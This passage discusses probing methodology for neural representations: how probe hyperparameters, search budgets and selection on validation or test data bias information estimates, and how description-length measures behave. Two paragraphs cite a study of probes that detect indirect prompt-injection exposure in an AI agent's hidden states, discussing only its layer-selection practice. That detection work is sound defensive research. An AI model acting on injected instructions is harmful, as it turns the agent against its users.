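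$$\hat{I}_{\ell c s} = \mu + a_\ell + b_c + g_{\ell c} + \varepsilon_{\ell c s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole grid. The layer effect $a_\ell$ is the amount by which a layer's average differs from $\mu$, and the configuration effect $b_c$ is the amount by which a configuration's average differs from $\mu$. The *interaction* $g_{\ell c}$ is any extra advantage or disadvantage that a configuration has on a particular layer, and $\varepsilon_{\ell c s}$ is the variation between seeds.

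Subtracting the estimates for two layers in the same configuration removes $\mu$ and $b_c$:

$$\hat{I}_{1cs} - \hat{I}_{2cs} = (a_1 - a_2) + (g_{1c} - g_{2c}) + (\varepsilon_{1cs} - \varepsilon_{2cs})$$

The spread across configurations can therefore be huge without affecting the comparison between layers. Only the interaction and the seed noise can reverse it.

The following invented estimates, in bits, illustrate both possibilities. Each is an average over four seeds.

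| Configuration | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 8 minus layer 4 | Layer 12 minus layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.54 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| MLP, 50 units | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.66 | +0.13 | −0.02 |
| MLP, 500 units | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | +0.11 | −0.12 |
| MLP, 500 units, overtrained | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | +0.12 | 0.00 |

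The estimate for layer 4 more than doubles from the linear probe to the 500-unit MLP. Across configurations, the estimates for layers 4 and 8 each have a standard deviation of 0.14 bits. But the estimate for layer 8 is higher by 0.11 to 0.13 bits in every row, and the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.008 bits. A researcher could confidently report that layer 8 has the higher estimate, but reporting that "layer 8 has 0.59 bits" would mean little.

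Layers 8 and 12 have the same average but are not equivalent. Layer 12 scores better by 0.12 bits with the linear probe, and layer 8 scores better by the same amount with the 500-unit MLP. This may be because layer 12 encodes the label in a simpler form and layer 8 retains more information about it. If the goal is to estimate usable information, both results can be correct. If the ranking reversed between two learning rates with the same architecture, that explanation would not apply, and at least one of the probes would be badly trained.

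The spread across seeds shows which reversals are larger than the noise. If single estimates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits, the standard deviation is 0.01 for an average over four seeds and 0.014 for the difference between two such averages. The 0.12-bit differences are far larger than that, but the two 0.02-bit differences between layers 8 and 12 could easily be noise. Seed noise alone could also account for all the variation in the difference between layers 4 and 8, so there is no evidence of an interaction there. Zhu and Rudzicz report averages over their four seeds without the spread, so readers can't make this check.

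The spread of estimates across configurations depends partly on which settings the researcher includes in the grid. Adding a learning rate that is far too low produces estimates near zero and increases the standard deviation. A useful summary therefore states the range of each setting and repeats the comparison using only configurations whose validation loss is close to the best for that architecture.

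Averaging scores over representations can hide whether hyperparameters change how those representations rank. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect whether an AI agent has encountered malicious instructions hidden in its input. It sweeps the learning rate and batch size of a linear probe on layers 12, 18 and 24 of Qwen3-8B, and reports the mean AUROC of the three layers. The mean shows whether a setting works well overall, but not whether changing the batch size would change which layer scores highest.

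### The best of many looks too good

A researcher who tries many configurations and keeps the one with the best validation score selects partly for luck. Suppose all the configurations are equally good, and each validation score has independent normal noise with the same standard deviation. On average, the best score overstates the configuration's true performance by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 configurations, 2.2 with 50, and 3.2 with 1,000, and this bias keeps growing slowly as more are added.

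A validation set of about 400 words would give the same standard error as the Marathi test set, 0.07 bits. The best of 50 equally good configurations would then look about 0.16 bits better than it is. With 25,000 validation words, it would look 0.02 bits better.

Real searches are less biased than this because every configuration uses the same validation data. A sample with many easy words lowers all the losses together, which doesn't favor any configuration. Only noise specific to a configuration affects the choice. If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.9, the bias falls from 0.16 bits to 0.05.

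Real differences in quality reduce the bias further, because a configuration that is much better than the rest will win without luck. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the configuration-specific noise, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the configurations' true quality, and $e_n$ the 1.5, 2.2 or 3.2 from above. If both are normally distributed, the bias is

$$e_n \, \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+\tau^2}}.$$

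In the example, $s$ is 0.022 bits. If the true quality varies by 0.14 bits, as in the table, the bias falls to about 0.01 bits. Many grids contain a cluster of good configurations that are almost equal, so the actual bias is likely to be between 0.01 and 0.05 bits.

A separate test set removes this bias. The researcher chooses the configuration on the validation data, then measures its cross-entropy once on test data that wasn't used to choose it. Any chance advantage the configuration had on the validation data doesn't carry over to the test data, so the information estimate is again a lower bound on average.

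Choosing hyperparameters on the test data reintroduces the bias. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reports only the layer with the highest AUROC for each model, and uses the same held-out data to choose the layer and compute the reported score. Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so the bias may be small, but we can't determine its size from the reported scores. The paper suggests that practitioners choose the layer using a small, separate set of labelled examples.

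However, a test set doesn't make unequal searches comparable. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) repeatedly draws between 1 and 50 trained models from a larger pool and chooses the one with the best validation score. When the models differ in their hyperparameters, validation scores predict test scores reasonably well, so a longer search finds a model that also does better on the test set. If we try 50 probe configurations on one layer and five on another, the first layer has an advantage even on test data that played no part in the search.

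### Random search

Random search draws each configuration at random from stated ranges instead of working through a grid. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues used it to train 50 probes and chose the best, varying the number of layers, the hidden size and the dropout rate. Each hidden layer had half as many units as the one before. For the baseline that learned a new vector for each word, they also varied the vector's length. With three kinds of representation, two tasks and eleven languages, this comes to 3,300 probes.

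The protocol gives every representation the same number of attempts, selects configurations by the same quantity that it reports, and doesn't use the test data to choose among them. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on how many hyperparameters there are. If 5% of the configurations in the search space are good, 50 draws will include at least one of them 92% of the time, compared with 40% for 10 draws.

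Fifty draws did not eliminate the learning gap. On Turkish parts of speech, the estimate was 2.67 bits for BERT and 2.80 for fastText. As in Basque, the true figure for BERT should be at least as high as the one for fastText, so the best of the 50 BERT probes missed at least 0.13 bits, apart from sampling error. With 10,023 test words, that error should be only a few hundredths of a bit. One can't tell from the best probe's score whether the search was too short, the search was too narrow (the learning rate is not among the listed settings), or 37,769 training words were too few.

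The other 49 scores could help. *Show Your Work* (2019) uses the results of one random search to estimate how good the best configuration would be, on average, after a shorter search. The draws are independent, so the chance that the best of $n$ scores is at most $v$ is the chance that a single score is at most $v$, raised to the power $n$. With $B$ scores sorted from lowest to highest, $v_1 \le \dots \le v_B$, a simple estimate of the expected best of $n$ is

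$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

Suppose the four configurations in the invented table came from a random search and the estimates are validation scores. A researcher who trains one probe should expect a score of 0.59 bits on either layer 8 or layer 12. With the best of two draws, the expected score is 0.66 bits on layer 8 and 0.62 on layer 12, and layer 8 stays ahead in longer searches. If the expected best score has leveled off by 50 draws, further draws from the same ranges would probably add little, and the remaining gap has some other cause.

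Such curves are uncertain when the search is short. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) checks this using two text classifiers with 100 random configurations each. It repeatedly samples 15 to 30 of the 100 configurations and counts how often the samples rank the wrong classifier first. The same procedure works for two layers of a network. If small samples from a large search often reverse the order of the layers, a search of that size is too small to rank them reliably.

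### Matched search budgets in a study of EEG encoders

*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* shows how much an unsuitable configuration can distort a comparison. It re-examines a claim by Dani and Liebe about BIOT and CBraMod, two networks pretrained on electrical recordings of the brain (EEG). Dani and Liebe reported that training each network's last block further on unlabelled recordings made its representations much better for detecting seizures, raising a probe's AUROC (multiplied by 100) by 36.2 points for BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod.

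Most of this gain came from errors in the comparison rather than the probes' hyperparameters. By default, the released code adapted a network with random weights and compared it with a pretrained one. For CBraMod, the probe also used the output of a layer meant for reconstructing the input, with dropout on. Using pretrained weights and probing the encoder's output with dropout off changed the gains to −0.6 points for BIOT and +0.01 for CBraMod.

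BIOT still appeared to benefit from adaptation in some other tests. These used a fixed recipe for every probe, with a learning rate of 0.0004 and 10 epochs. The study then searched for the best configuration separately for each representation, with the same search budget for all of them. The gains from adaptation, in AUROC points, mostly vanished:

| Recordings | Fixed recipe | 16 configurations, up to 200 epochs | 30 configurations, up to 500 epochs |
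|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT, five patient splits | +1.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Siena, five patient splits | +9.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| Siena with filtered signals, five patient splits | +4.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| CHB-MIT, original split, rescaled input | +8.8 | +0.9 | +0.6 |

The representations were identical in all three columns, so the changes came entirely from the probes. The fixed recipe left the probes undertrained. On the Siena recordings, tuning raised the score of the unadapted network from 51.3, barely above chance, to 73.6. Two other versions of the adaptation, which used a much higher learning rate, had gains of about 21 points under the fixed recipe and about 3 after tuning.

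Differences in scale probably explain some of the other distortions. The representations from a randomly initialised BIOT were 3.5 to 11 times larger than those from the pretrained one, so the same learning rate had a much greater effect on them. On the original CHB-MIT split, the random network with its last block adapted beat the adapted pretrained network by 35.8 points under the fixed recipe and 11.4 after tuning. Tuning affected comparisons between pretrained and random networks much more for BIOT than for CBraMod. It changed the sign of 7 of 16 differences for BIOT, though six of the seven had been small before tuning, and none of the 16 for CBraMod.

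The larger search combined six learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01 with five weight decays from 0 to 1. It selected both the configuration and the stopping epoch by validation AUROC, and used the test data only afterwards. A study measuring information in bits would select by cross-entropy instead. Across 18 comparisons, the gains from adaptation ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. Twelve were statistically equivalent to zero within a margin of 3 points and the other six were inconclusive, so the results do not prove that adaptation is useless.

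On CHB-MIT, differences between groups of test patients accounted for 56% to 100% of the variance in average scores. Running more seeds on one patient split would therefore have made the results look more precise without showing whether they held for other patients.

### Winners on the edge of the grid

In the 30-configuration EEG search, 864 of the 1,010 chosen configurations (86%) were on an edge of the grid, so better values may lie outside it. However, 18 of the 30 configurations in this six-by-five grid are on an edge, so choosing at random would put 60% of the choices there. One edge also consists of configurations with no weight decay, and a researcher can't extend the grid below zero.

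The pattern is clearer for the learning rate. The highest value, 0.01, was the best one 428 times (42%), compared with the 17% expected by chance. A higher learning rate might have improved some of these probes, but the study had already widened its grid once and its protocol didn't allow a second expansion. Counting the winners at the edge of the grid separately for each hyperparameter is more informative than a single total, because it shows which range to extend.

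Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good probes either. If a grid contains the best learning rate for one representation but stops short of the best one for another, the comparison is still unfair even if both get 30 attempts. Standardising the representations helps because it gives them similar scales, so the same range of learning rates suits both. Under the fixed recipe, standardising alone brought every average gain from adaptation to within 2 points of zero.

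*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes another approach to comparing nested sets of inputs. It measures what an auditor could learn about a model from increasing levels of access. At each level, it trains all 64 combinations of three hyperparameters with four values each, and repeats the search with eight seeds, for 512 probes in total. Each level's probe starts from the solution for the level below and keeps that solution if training doesn't improve on it. More access is therefore unlikely to produce a much worse score just because the larger probe is harder to train. However, higher levels benefit from the training at all the levels below them, so the levels don't receive equal amounts of training.

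### Checks that try only two settings

Many studies test robustness with far fewer configurations. In *Why DiT Models Underperform as Representation Learners without Long Skip Connections*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that turn noise into pictures, and estimated how much information each layer carries about the finished image and about the noise. Their estimator, MINE, trains a small network to tell matching pairs of activations and targets from mismatched ones, so it has hyperparameters, like a probe. They noted that MINE can be sensitive and ran it with three seeds on each of two settings: 512 hidden channels with 600 training steps, and 1,024 channels with 1,000 steps. Both settings supported their conclusion that connections skipping over the middle layers leave those layers with less information about the noise and more about the image.

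The second setting has a larger network and a longer training run, so the check only tests increasing both together. If 600 steps were too few for the smaller network, 1,000 may also have been too few for the larger one. Two opposite effects could also have cancelled each other out. The agreement between the two settings therefore adds little support for the conclusion, though the layers with skip connections also did better on tasks such as matching points between images, which does support it.

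Agreement between two probe configurations is weak evidence that a conclusion is robust. If a conclusion fails in 40% of reasonable configurations, two drawn at random will still both support it 36% of the time. When two random configurations both support a conclusion, a researcher can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 78%. If 50 random configurations all support it, the researcher can rule out failure rates above about 6%.

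Larger searches are affordable because probes are small and researchers can compute the representations once and reuse them. Training 30,300 probes in the expanded EEG search cost about $226 in cloud computing, or less than one cent per probe.

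## Description length and the amount of training data

An information estimate reflects how well the final probe predicts new labels, but not how many examples the probe needed or how complicated a rule it had to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed also measuring that effort in bits. Their measure, the *description length*, is the total number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits that account for the probe itself. They claim that it also makes it unnecessary to search over probe settings.

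### The online code

A sender has the representations and their labels, and a receiver has only the representations. If both had the same trained probe, the sender could transmit each label in $-\log_2 q$ bits, where $q$ is the probability the probe gives that label. The total would be the probe's cross-entropy times the number of labels. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has about two million weights. Sending them all as ordinary numbers would take far more bits than sending the labels without a probe.

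The *online code*, or prequential code, gets around this by letting the receiver train the probe too. The two parties first agree on the architecture, the training procedure and the random seed. They then proceed in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels with a uniform code, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels.
2. Both parties train a probe on the labels sent so far. They follow the same procedure with the same seed, so their probes are identical.
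3. The sender uses this probe's probabilities to transmit the next block.
4. Both parties train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they continue until the receiver has every label.

If the blocks end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the code length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 q_i(y_j \mid r_j).$$

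Each block is held-out data for the probe that encodes it. Here is an invented example with 800 balanced binary labels and two representations, A and B:

| Labels sent | Labels the probe was trained on | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total bits | | 400 | 490 |

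The last probes for A and B both had a loss of 0.4 bits, so the information estimate is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits for both representations. B's code is 90 bits longer because its early probes had higher loss than A's. Voita and Titov also report *compression*, the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the online code, which is 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B.

They calculate the model's description length by subtracting, from the total code length, the number of bits the labels would take if the receiver already had a probe trained on all the data. If that probe also has a loss of 0.4 bits per label, the labels take 320 bits, which leaves a model description length of 80 bits for A and 170 for B. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this reading some formal support by proving that a surplus of this kind is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. That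 description uses the distribution of weights the training algorithm tends to produce, so a different algorithm can give a different model description length for the same representation.

The code length also has a simple relation to the family gap and the learning gap. If we count the uniform code as the prediction of an untrained probe, the expected length is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{online}}] = n\,H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} (\text{learning gap of the probe that encodes label } j).$$

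The first term contains the family gap, and the second adds up the learning gaps at every stage of training. Any hyperparameter that affects either gap therefore affects the description length.

### The variational code

The *variational code* sends the probe explicitly. The two parties agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights $\theta$, and training finds a second distribution, $\beta$, that minimises

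$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log_2 q_\theta(y_j \mid r_j)\right].$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels. If the exact value of a weight hardly matters, $\beta$ can be wide for that weight, and the sender saves bits by describing it imprecisely. A weight for which $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ takes no bits to describe.

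The number of bits needed to encode the probe depends on the prior $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training gives a weight a distribution $\beta$ with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. Encoding that weight takes 2.8 bits. With a prior standard deviation of 10, it takes 5.9 bits. Over 40,000 such weights the difference is about 125 kilobits, though training would offset part of this by choosing a different $\beta$.

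Voita and Titov used a prior that favours removing units from the probe. For the first ELMo layer above the word embeddings, they started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After training on parts of speech, 55 units remained in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second. After training on the random tags of Hewitt and Liang's control task, 272 and 260 remained. Training with the variational code therefore also determines the probe's architecture, within the limits set by the prior and the starting size.

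Variational and online codes should give similar results if both measure how strongly representations and labels are related. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) found that variational codes for image classifiers were much longer than online ones. Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed closely, and they suggest that the earlier gap came from the particular variational method used.

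However, their tables include cases where the two codes disagree. They compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the embeddings had random weights, on seven language tasks. For named entity recognition and relation classification, the variational code was shorter for layer 1 of the trained network, while the online code was shorter for layer 2, though only slightly. For coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code for layer 2 was 56.8 kilobits with trained weights and 54.3 with random ones, whereas the online code was 55 kilobits with trained weights and 65 with random ones. A researcher who used only the variational code would have concluded that training made this layer slightly worse for the task.

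### Ten architectures

For their main test of stability, Voita and Titov returned to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, with 950,028 training words and 45 tags. They trained probes with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 ReLU units on the embedding layer of ELMo (layer 0) and the two layers above it. The first online block was 0.1% of the data and the last was half of it. These are the ranges across the ten architectures:

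| Task | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Accuracy (%) | 93.5–93.7 | 97.5–97.8 | 97.0–97.3 |
| | Online code (kilobits) | 163–173 | 87–96 | 107–116 |
| | Variational code (kilobits) | 159–163 | 82–85 | 99–103 |
| Control | Accuracy (%) | 92.7–97.2 | 82.0–92.7 | 75.0–89.4 |
| | Online code (kilobits) | 275–438 | 477–790 | 696–1,016 |
| | Variational code (kilobits) | 254–336 | 468–648 | 611–875 |

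On the real task, the ranges of code lengths for the three layers do not overlap, so the order is the same for every architecture. Accuracy also gives that order in all ten cases. The sweep therefore shows that description length ranks the layers consistently, but not that it ranks them more consistently than accuracy does.

The evidence from random seeds is more favourable to description length. The default probe's accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2 with seed 1, but 97.38% and 97.48% with seed 0, which reverses the order. Across five seeds, the code lengths for the two layers remained clearly different. Accuracy is so close to its ceiling that the layers differ by only a fraction of a percentage point, whereas the default probe's online code is about 20% longer for layer 2 than for layer 1.

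Voita and Titov emphasize their results for layer 0. There, accuracy was higher on the control task than on real parts of speech for eight of the ten probe architectures, all except the two with only 50 units per layer. The online code was longer for the control task with all ten, by 109 to 274 kilobits. They conclude that accuracy gives the wrong result in those eight settings and that description length always gives the right one.

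Layer 0 represents each word without its context, which is enough to determine its control tag but not always its real part of speech. Once the probe has seen enough data, it can therefore predict the control labels more accurately than the real ones, so calling the accuracy result wrong is too strong. The control labels take more bits to send because the tags are random and any code needs bits for each new word's tag. With 40,000 distinct words and about 4 bits per tag, for instance, these tags alone would take 160 kilobits. Description length includes those bits, while accuracy measures only how well the trained probe predicts the labels.

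### Is a search for settings unnecessary?

The ten architectures differed only in depth and width, and all the probes had at least one hidden layer. Voita and Titov trained them with the Adam optimiser, starting from a learning rate of 0.001. They did not vary the batch size, weight decay or learning rate, so the sweep can't show that description length is stable when these change.

Description length is probably sensitive to probe hyperparameters in some cases, because the online code is a sum of held-out losses and overconfidence raises each of them. An extra 0.02 bits per word adds 19 kilobits over 950,028 words, as much as the smallest gap between layers 1 and 2 in the sweep. If a learning rate suited one layer but added 0.02 bits per word to the other's loss, it could hide the difference between them. The earliest probes are the most prone to overconfidence, because they train on as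 few as 950 words.

The probe's depth and width still changed some of the results. For layer 2, the control task's online code was 696 kilobits long with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 1,016 kilobits with one hidden layer of 50 units. At layer 0, the control task's code was 1.7 times as long as the real task's with the 1,000-unit probe and 2.7 times as long with the 50-unit probe. Voita and Titov's qualitative conclusion still holds, but the size of the contrast depends on the probe. The narrow probes had the longer control codes, so the online code doesn't penalise width as such. A narrow probe has trouble storing thousands of random tags, and the labels it can't predict take many bits to send.

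Description length theory also allows a hyperparameter search. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) notes that the "model" in an online code includes the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser and its hyperparameters, and that the bits needed to describe these should count when comparing very different approaches. For a grid of probes, few bits are needed. A sender who tries 10,000 configurations can use the best one and identify it to the receiver with $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13$ bits, which is negligible if the search saves several kilobits. With those bits included, the result is still a valid code, so its expected length is at least $n\,H(Y \mid R)$ despite the selection.

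Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, recommend such a search. They use the *Bayesian evidence*, the probability that a family of probes assigns to all the labels when averaged over the prior on its weights. Its negative logarithm is a description length. For each representation, they compare linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and choose the depth and weight decay with the highest evidence. Weight decay acts as the prior, so the method fits the prior to the data.

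Across 28 language tasks, the best probe varied by task and representation. It was always linear for random vectors, but for the other representations it usually had at least one hidden layer when the task was about words or grammatical relations. Weak regularisation reduced the evidence for a linear probe on BERT's representations of German, and the gap between the probe's training and test losses widened. Immer and colleagues conclude that a single probe configuration might be misleading, which is hard to reconcile with Voita and Titov's claim.

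### The loss-data curve

A larger dataset can also lengthen the code. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) object that this can change which representation looks best. They plot a probe's expected held-out loss against the number of training examples, which they call the *loss-data curve*. An ordinary probing result is the height of this curve at one dataset size, $n$, and the description length is the area under it from 0 to $n$. For a sufficiently flexible probe, the height that the curve approaches with unlimited data determines the mutual information. When the curves for two representations cross, their ranking depends on the dataset size the researcher chooses.

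Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with parity. Each input is a string of $d$ random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain fixed positions are 1. The exclusive-or example is the case of two bits. One representation is the raw input, and the other is a copy of the label that is wrong with some fixed probability.

Suppose $d = 1{,}000$ and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. Once a probe on the copy has learned how reliable it is, its loss is about 0.47 bits per label, and more data can't improve it. A probe on the raw input can't predict the label at first. After about 1,000 examples, it can solve a system of linear equations to find the positions that matter, and its loss drops from 1 bit to zero. From then on, the raw input has the lower held-out loss. Its total code stays at about 1,000 bits, while the code for the noisy copy keeps growing and passes 1,000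 bits at about 2,100 examples. Between about 1,000 and 2,100 examples, held-out loss therefore favours the raw input, while description length favours the noisy copy.

The ELMo layer that looked best also changed with the amount of training data. Whitney and colleagues used the same part-of-speech task and the two-layer MLP from Voita and Titov's study, and averaged results over four random seeds at each dataset size. With 461 examples, the description length was 885 for layer 0, 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2, so layer 0 looked best. With 474,838 examples, the lengths were 92,403, 52,649 and 65,469, so layer 1 looked best by a wide margin.

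Layer 1 had the lower held-out loss at both training set sizes in this experiment. The loss was 0.74 for layer 1 and 0.75 for layer 0 at 461 examples, a difference small enough to be noise, and 0.08 and 0.17 at 474,838 examples. The two loss curves had probably just met at 461 examples, while the area under them still reflected layer 0's earlier lead. Description length responds to such a change more slowly than held-out loss because it always includes the bits used to encode the early labels.

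### Surplus description length and sample complexity

To remove the dependence on $n$, Whitney and colleagues ask how much it costs to learn a predictor of a stated quality. The researcher sets a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, and a probe solves the task when its expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$. If $L(n)$ is the expected held-out loss after training on $n$ examples, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\, L(n) - \varepsilon\big), \qquad \varepsilon\mathrm{SC} = \min\{\,n : L(n) \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

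*Surplus description length* (SDL) is the area between the loss-data curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$. *Epsilon sample complexity* (εSC) is the number of examples at which the curve first reaches that line.

In the invented example with 800 labels, suppose the tolerance is 0.5 bits. Representation A reaches it after 100 examples, with a surplus of 50 bits from the first block. Representation B needs 400 examples and has a surplus of 50 + 40 + 40 = 130 bits. More data would not change either result as long as the loss stays at or below 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.3 bits, neither representation reaches it. The researcher could then report only that A's surplus is more than 160 bits, B's is more than 250, and both need more than 400 examples.

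Whitney and colleagues report lower bounds of this kind when the data run out. With a tolerance of 0.1, their results for ELMo were:

| Examples available | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | SDL | > 479 | > 529 | > 562 |
| | εSC | > 461 | > 461 | > 461 |
| 474,838 | SDL | > 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| | εSC | > 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples, one layer has the shortest description length even though no layer supports a good predictor. The new measures give only lower bounds at that size, which indicates that the researcher needs more labels. With the larger dataset, layer 1 has the lowest value on both measures, and layer 0's loss is still above the tolerance. The sample complexities are coarse because each is the smallest dataset size tested at which the loss was low enough.

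The choice of $\varepsilon$ can change the ranking, much as the choice of $n$ did. Whitney and colleagues also compared three representations of handwritten digits. With 60 training examples, the loss was 0.70 for an eight-number summary from an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it), 0.88 for a network trained on photographs, and 1.54 for the raw pixels. With 31,936 examples, the losses were 0.13, 0.05 and 0.10, respectively. At a tolerance of 0.1, the photograph network ranked first by a wide margin, with a sample complexity of 3,395. At a tolerance of 0.75, the autoencoder would probably have ranked first, since its loss was already below 0.75 with 60 examples. The advantage of $\varepsilon$ is that it reflects what the researcher considers a useful predictor, whereas $n$ often reflects only how much data was available. Whitney and colleagues suggest training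 a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as the tolerance.

They also acknowledge that all of these measures depend on the probing algorithm, including hyperparameters such as the architecture. In the exclusive-or example, with any tolerance under 1 bit, both measures are infinite for a linear probe but can be small for a probe with two ReLU units. The parity example assumes a probe that solves linear equations. An MLP trained by gradient descent might not learn the rule from any practical amount of data, and the noisy copy would then continue to give better results. If the learning rate is too low for the number of steps, the probe will seem to need more examples than it does.

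### Excess description length

Surplus description length has a practical drawback when the tolerance is the best achievable loss, which researchers rarely know. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace it with the test loss that the final model actually reached:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = L_{\text{online}} - n\,L_{\text{test}}.$$

They developed this measure for fine-tuning language models, to distinguish bringing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. The formula applies equally to probes. For representation A in the invented example, a final test loss of 0.4 bits gives 400 − 320 = 80 bits. This resembles Voita and Titov's model cost, but it uses the loss on new data, so a final probe that has memorised its training labels can't make the figure look larger.

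Donoway and colleagues define the measure for a particular training algorithm, including its learning rate and other hyperparameters. They prove that its average is never negative if no update raises the expected loss on new data, and they warn that a large learning rate or too much training can break this condition. In the example, if further epochs made the final probe overconfident and raised its test loss to 0.55, the online code would still be 400 bits and the excess would be 400 − 440 = −40 bits. A negative average means that the training has made predictions worse, but a positive one doesn't show that the hyperparameters were good.

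### One code for many configurations

Whitney and colleagues suggested combining several algorithms to reduce the dependence on the probe. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, built a code that does this for image encoders. Every probe configuration in a grid predicts the next label, and the code combines these predictions, giving more weight to configurations that have predicted well so far. The code also allows the best configuration to change as the data grow, so it can use a linear probe for the early labels and a deeper probe for the later ones.

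The main grid for frozen encoders had 4,608 probes, with 576 combinations of training settings for each of eight architectures, from linear to seven hidden layers. Not knowing in advance which probe to use adds little to the code length. For 50,000 images and up to ten switches, Li and colleagues' bound on this addition is about 178 nats, while the full code for one encoder on an image dataset of that size was 55,906 nats.

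The most useful probe depth depended mainly on the task. For recognising objects and scenes in ordinary photographs, it was usually one hidden layer or none. For tasks such as judging an object's distance or angle, it was often three or more, and sometimes seven. A fixed linear probe would have been a poor choice for those tasks with every encoder.

Li and colleagues also found that the ranking of encoders by accuracy depended on the probe. Averaged over 19 tasks, a ResNet-50 trained on labelled images ranked third of six encoders by accuracy with linear probes, fifth by accuracy with the best MLPs, and sixth by description length. These shifts are weak evidence that the rankings are really inconsistent, because the average ranks of the encoders that changed places did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

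Switching selects among configurations automatically, but researchers still have to choose the grid. The batch size for these probes, for example, was always 32. The code length also depends on the rule for combining predictions. A mixture based on the assumption that one configuration was best throughout gave a much longer code than switching did, and Li and colleagues chose the switching rate that gave the shortest overall code.

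The way a probe learns from new labels also affects the code length. Voita and Titov trained a probe on each of a series of growing subsets of the data. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, instead kept training one network as labels arrived, while replaying earlier examples and adjusting the network's confidence. For a given amount of computation, this compared favourably with training block by block, and it produced far shorter codes for image datasets than those published earlier. Code lengths from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same updating procedure.

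### Data order and recent uses

The length of an online code can vary with the order of the data, unlike results from a fixed training set. Li and colleagues tested this by shuffling one dataset five times for the same encoder. The code length averaged 55,906 nats with a standard deviation of 134. The encoders ranked just above and below it had code lengths of 50,969 and 60,549 nats, so the order of the data could hardly have changed the ranking.

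The theoretical guarantees are weaker. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the difference between a trained probe's result and the best possible one. The bound for the variational code is the same as for an ordinary probe, but the bound for the online code is larger by a constant times $n/t_1$. When the first block holds 0.1% of the data, $n/t_1$ is 1,000. These bounds are for the worst case, and the shuffling test suggests that variation from data order, at least, can be far smaller in practice.

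Averaging the code length over several random orders of the data is sensible with small datasets, where a few unusual labels in the first blocks can affect every later probe. The averaging doesn't measure the effect of the probe's width or learning rate, which stay the same when the data are shuffled.

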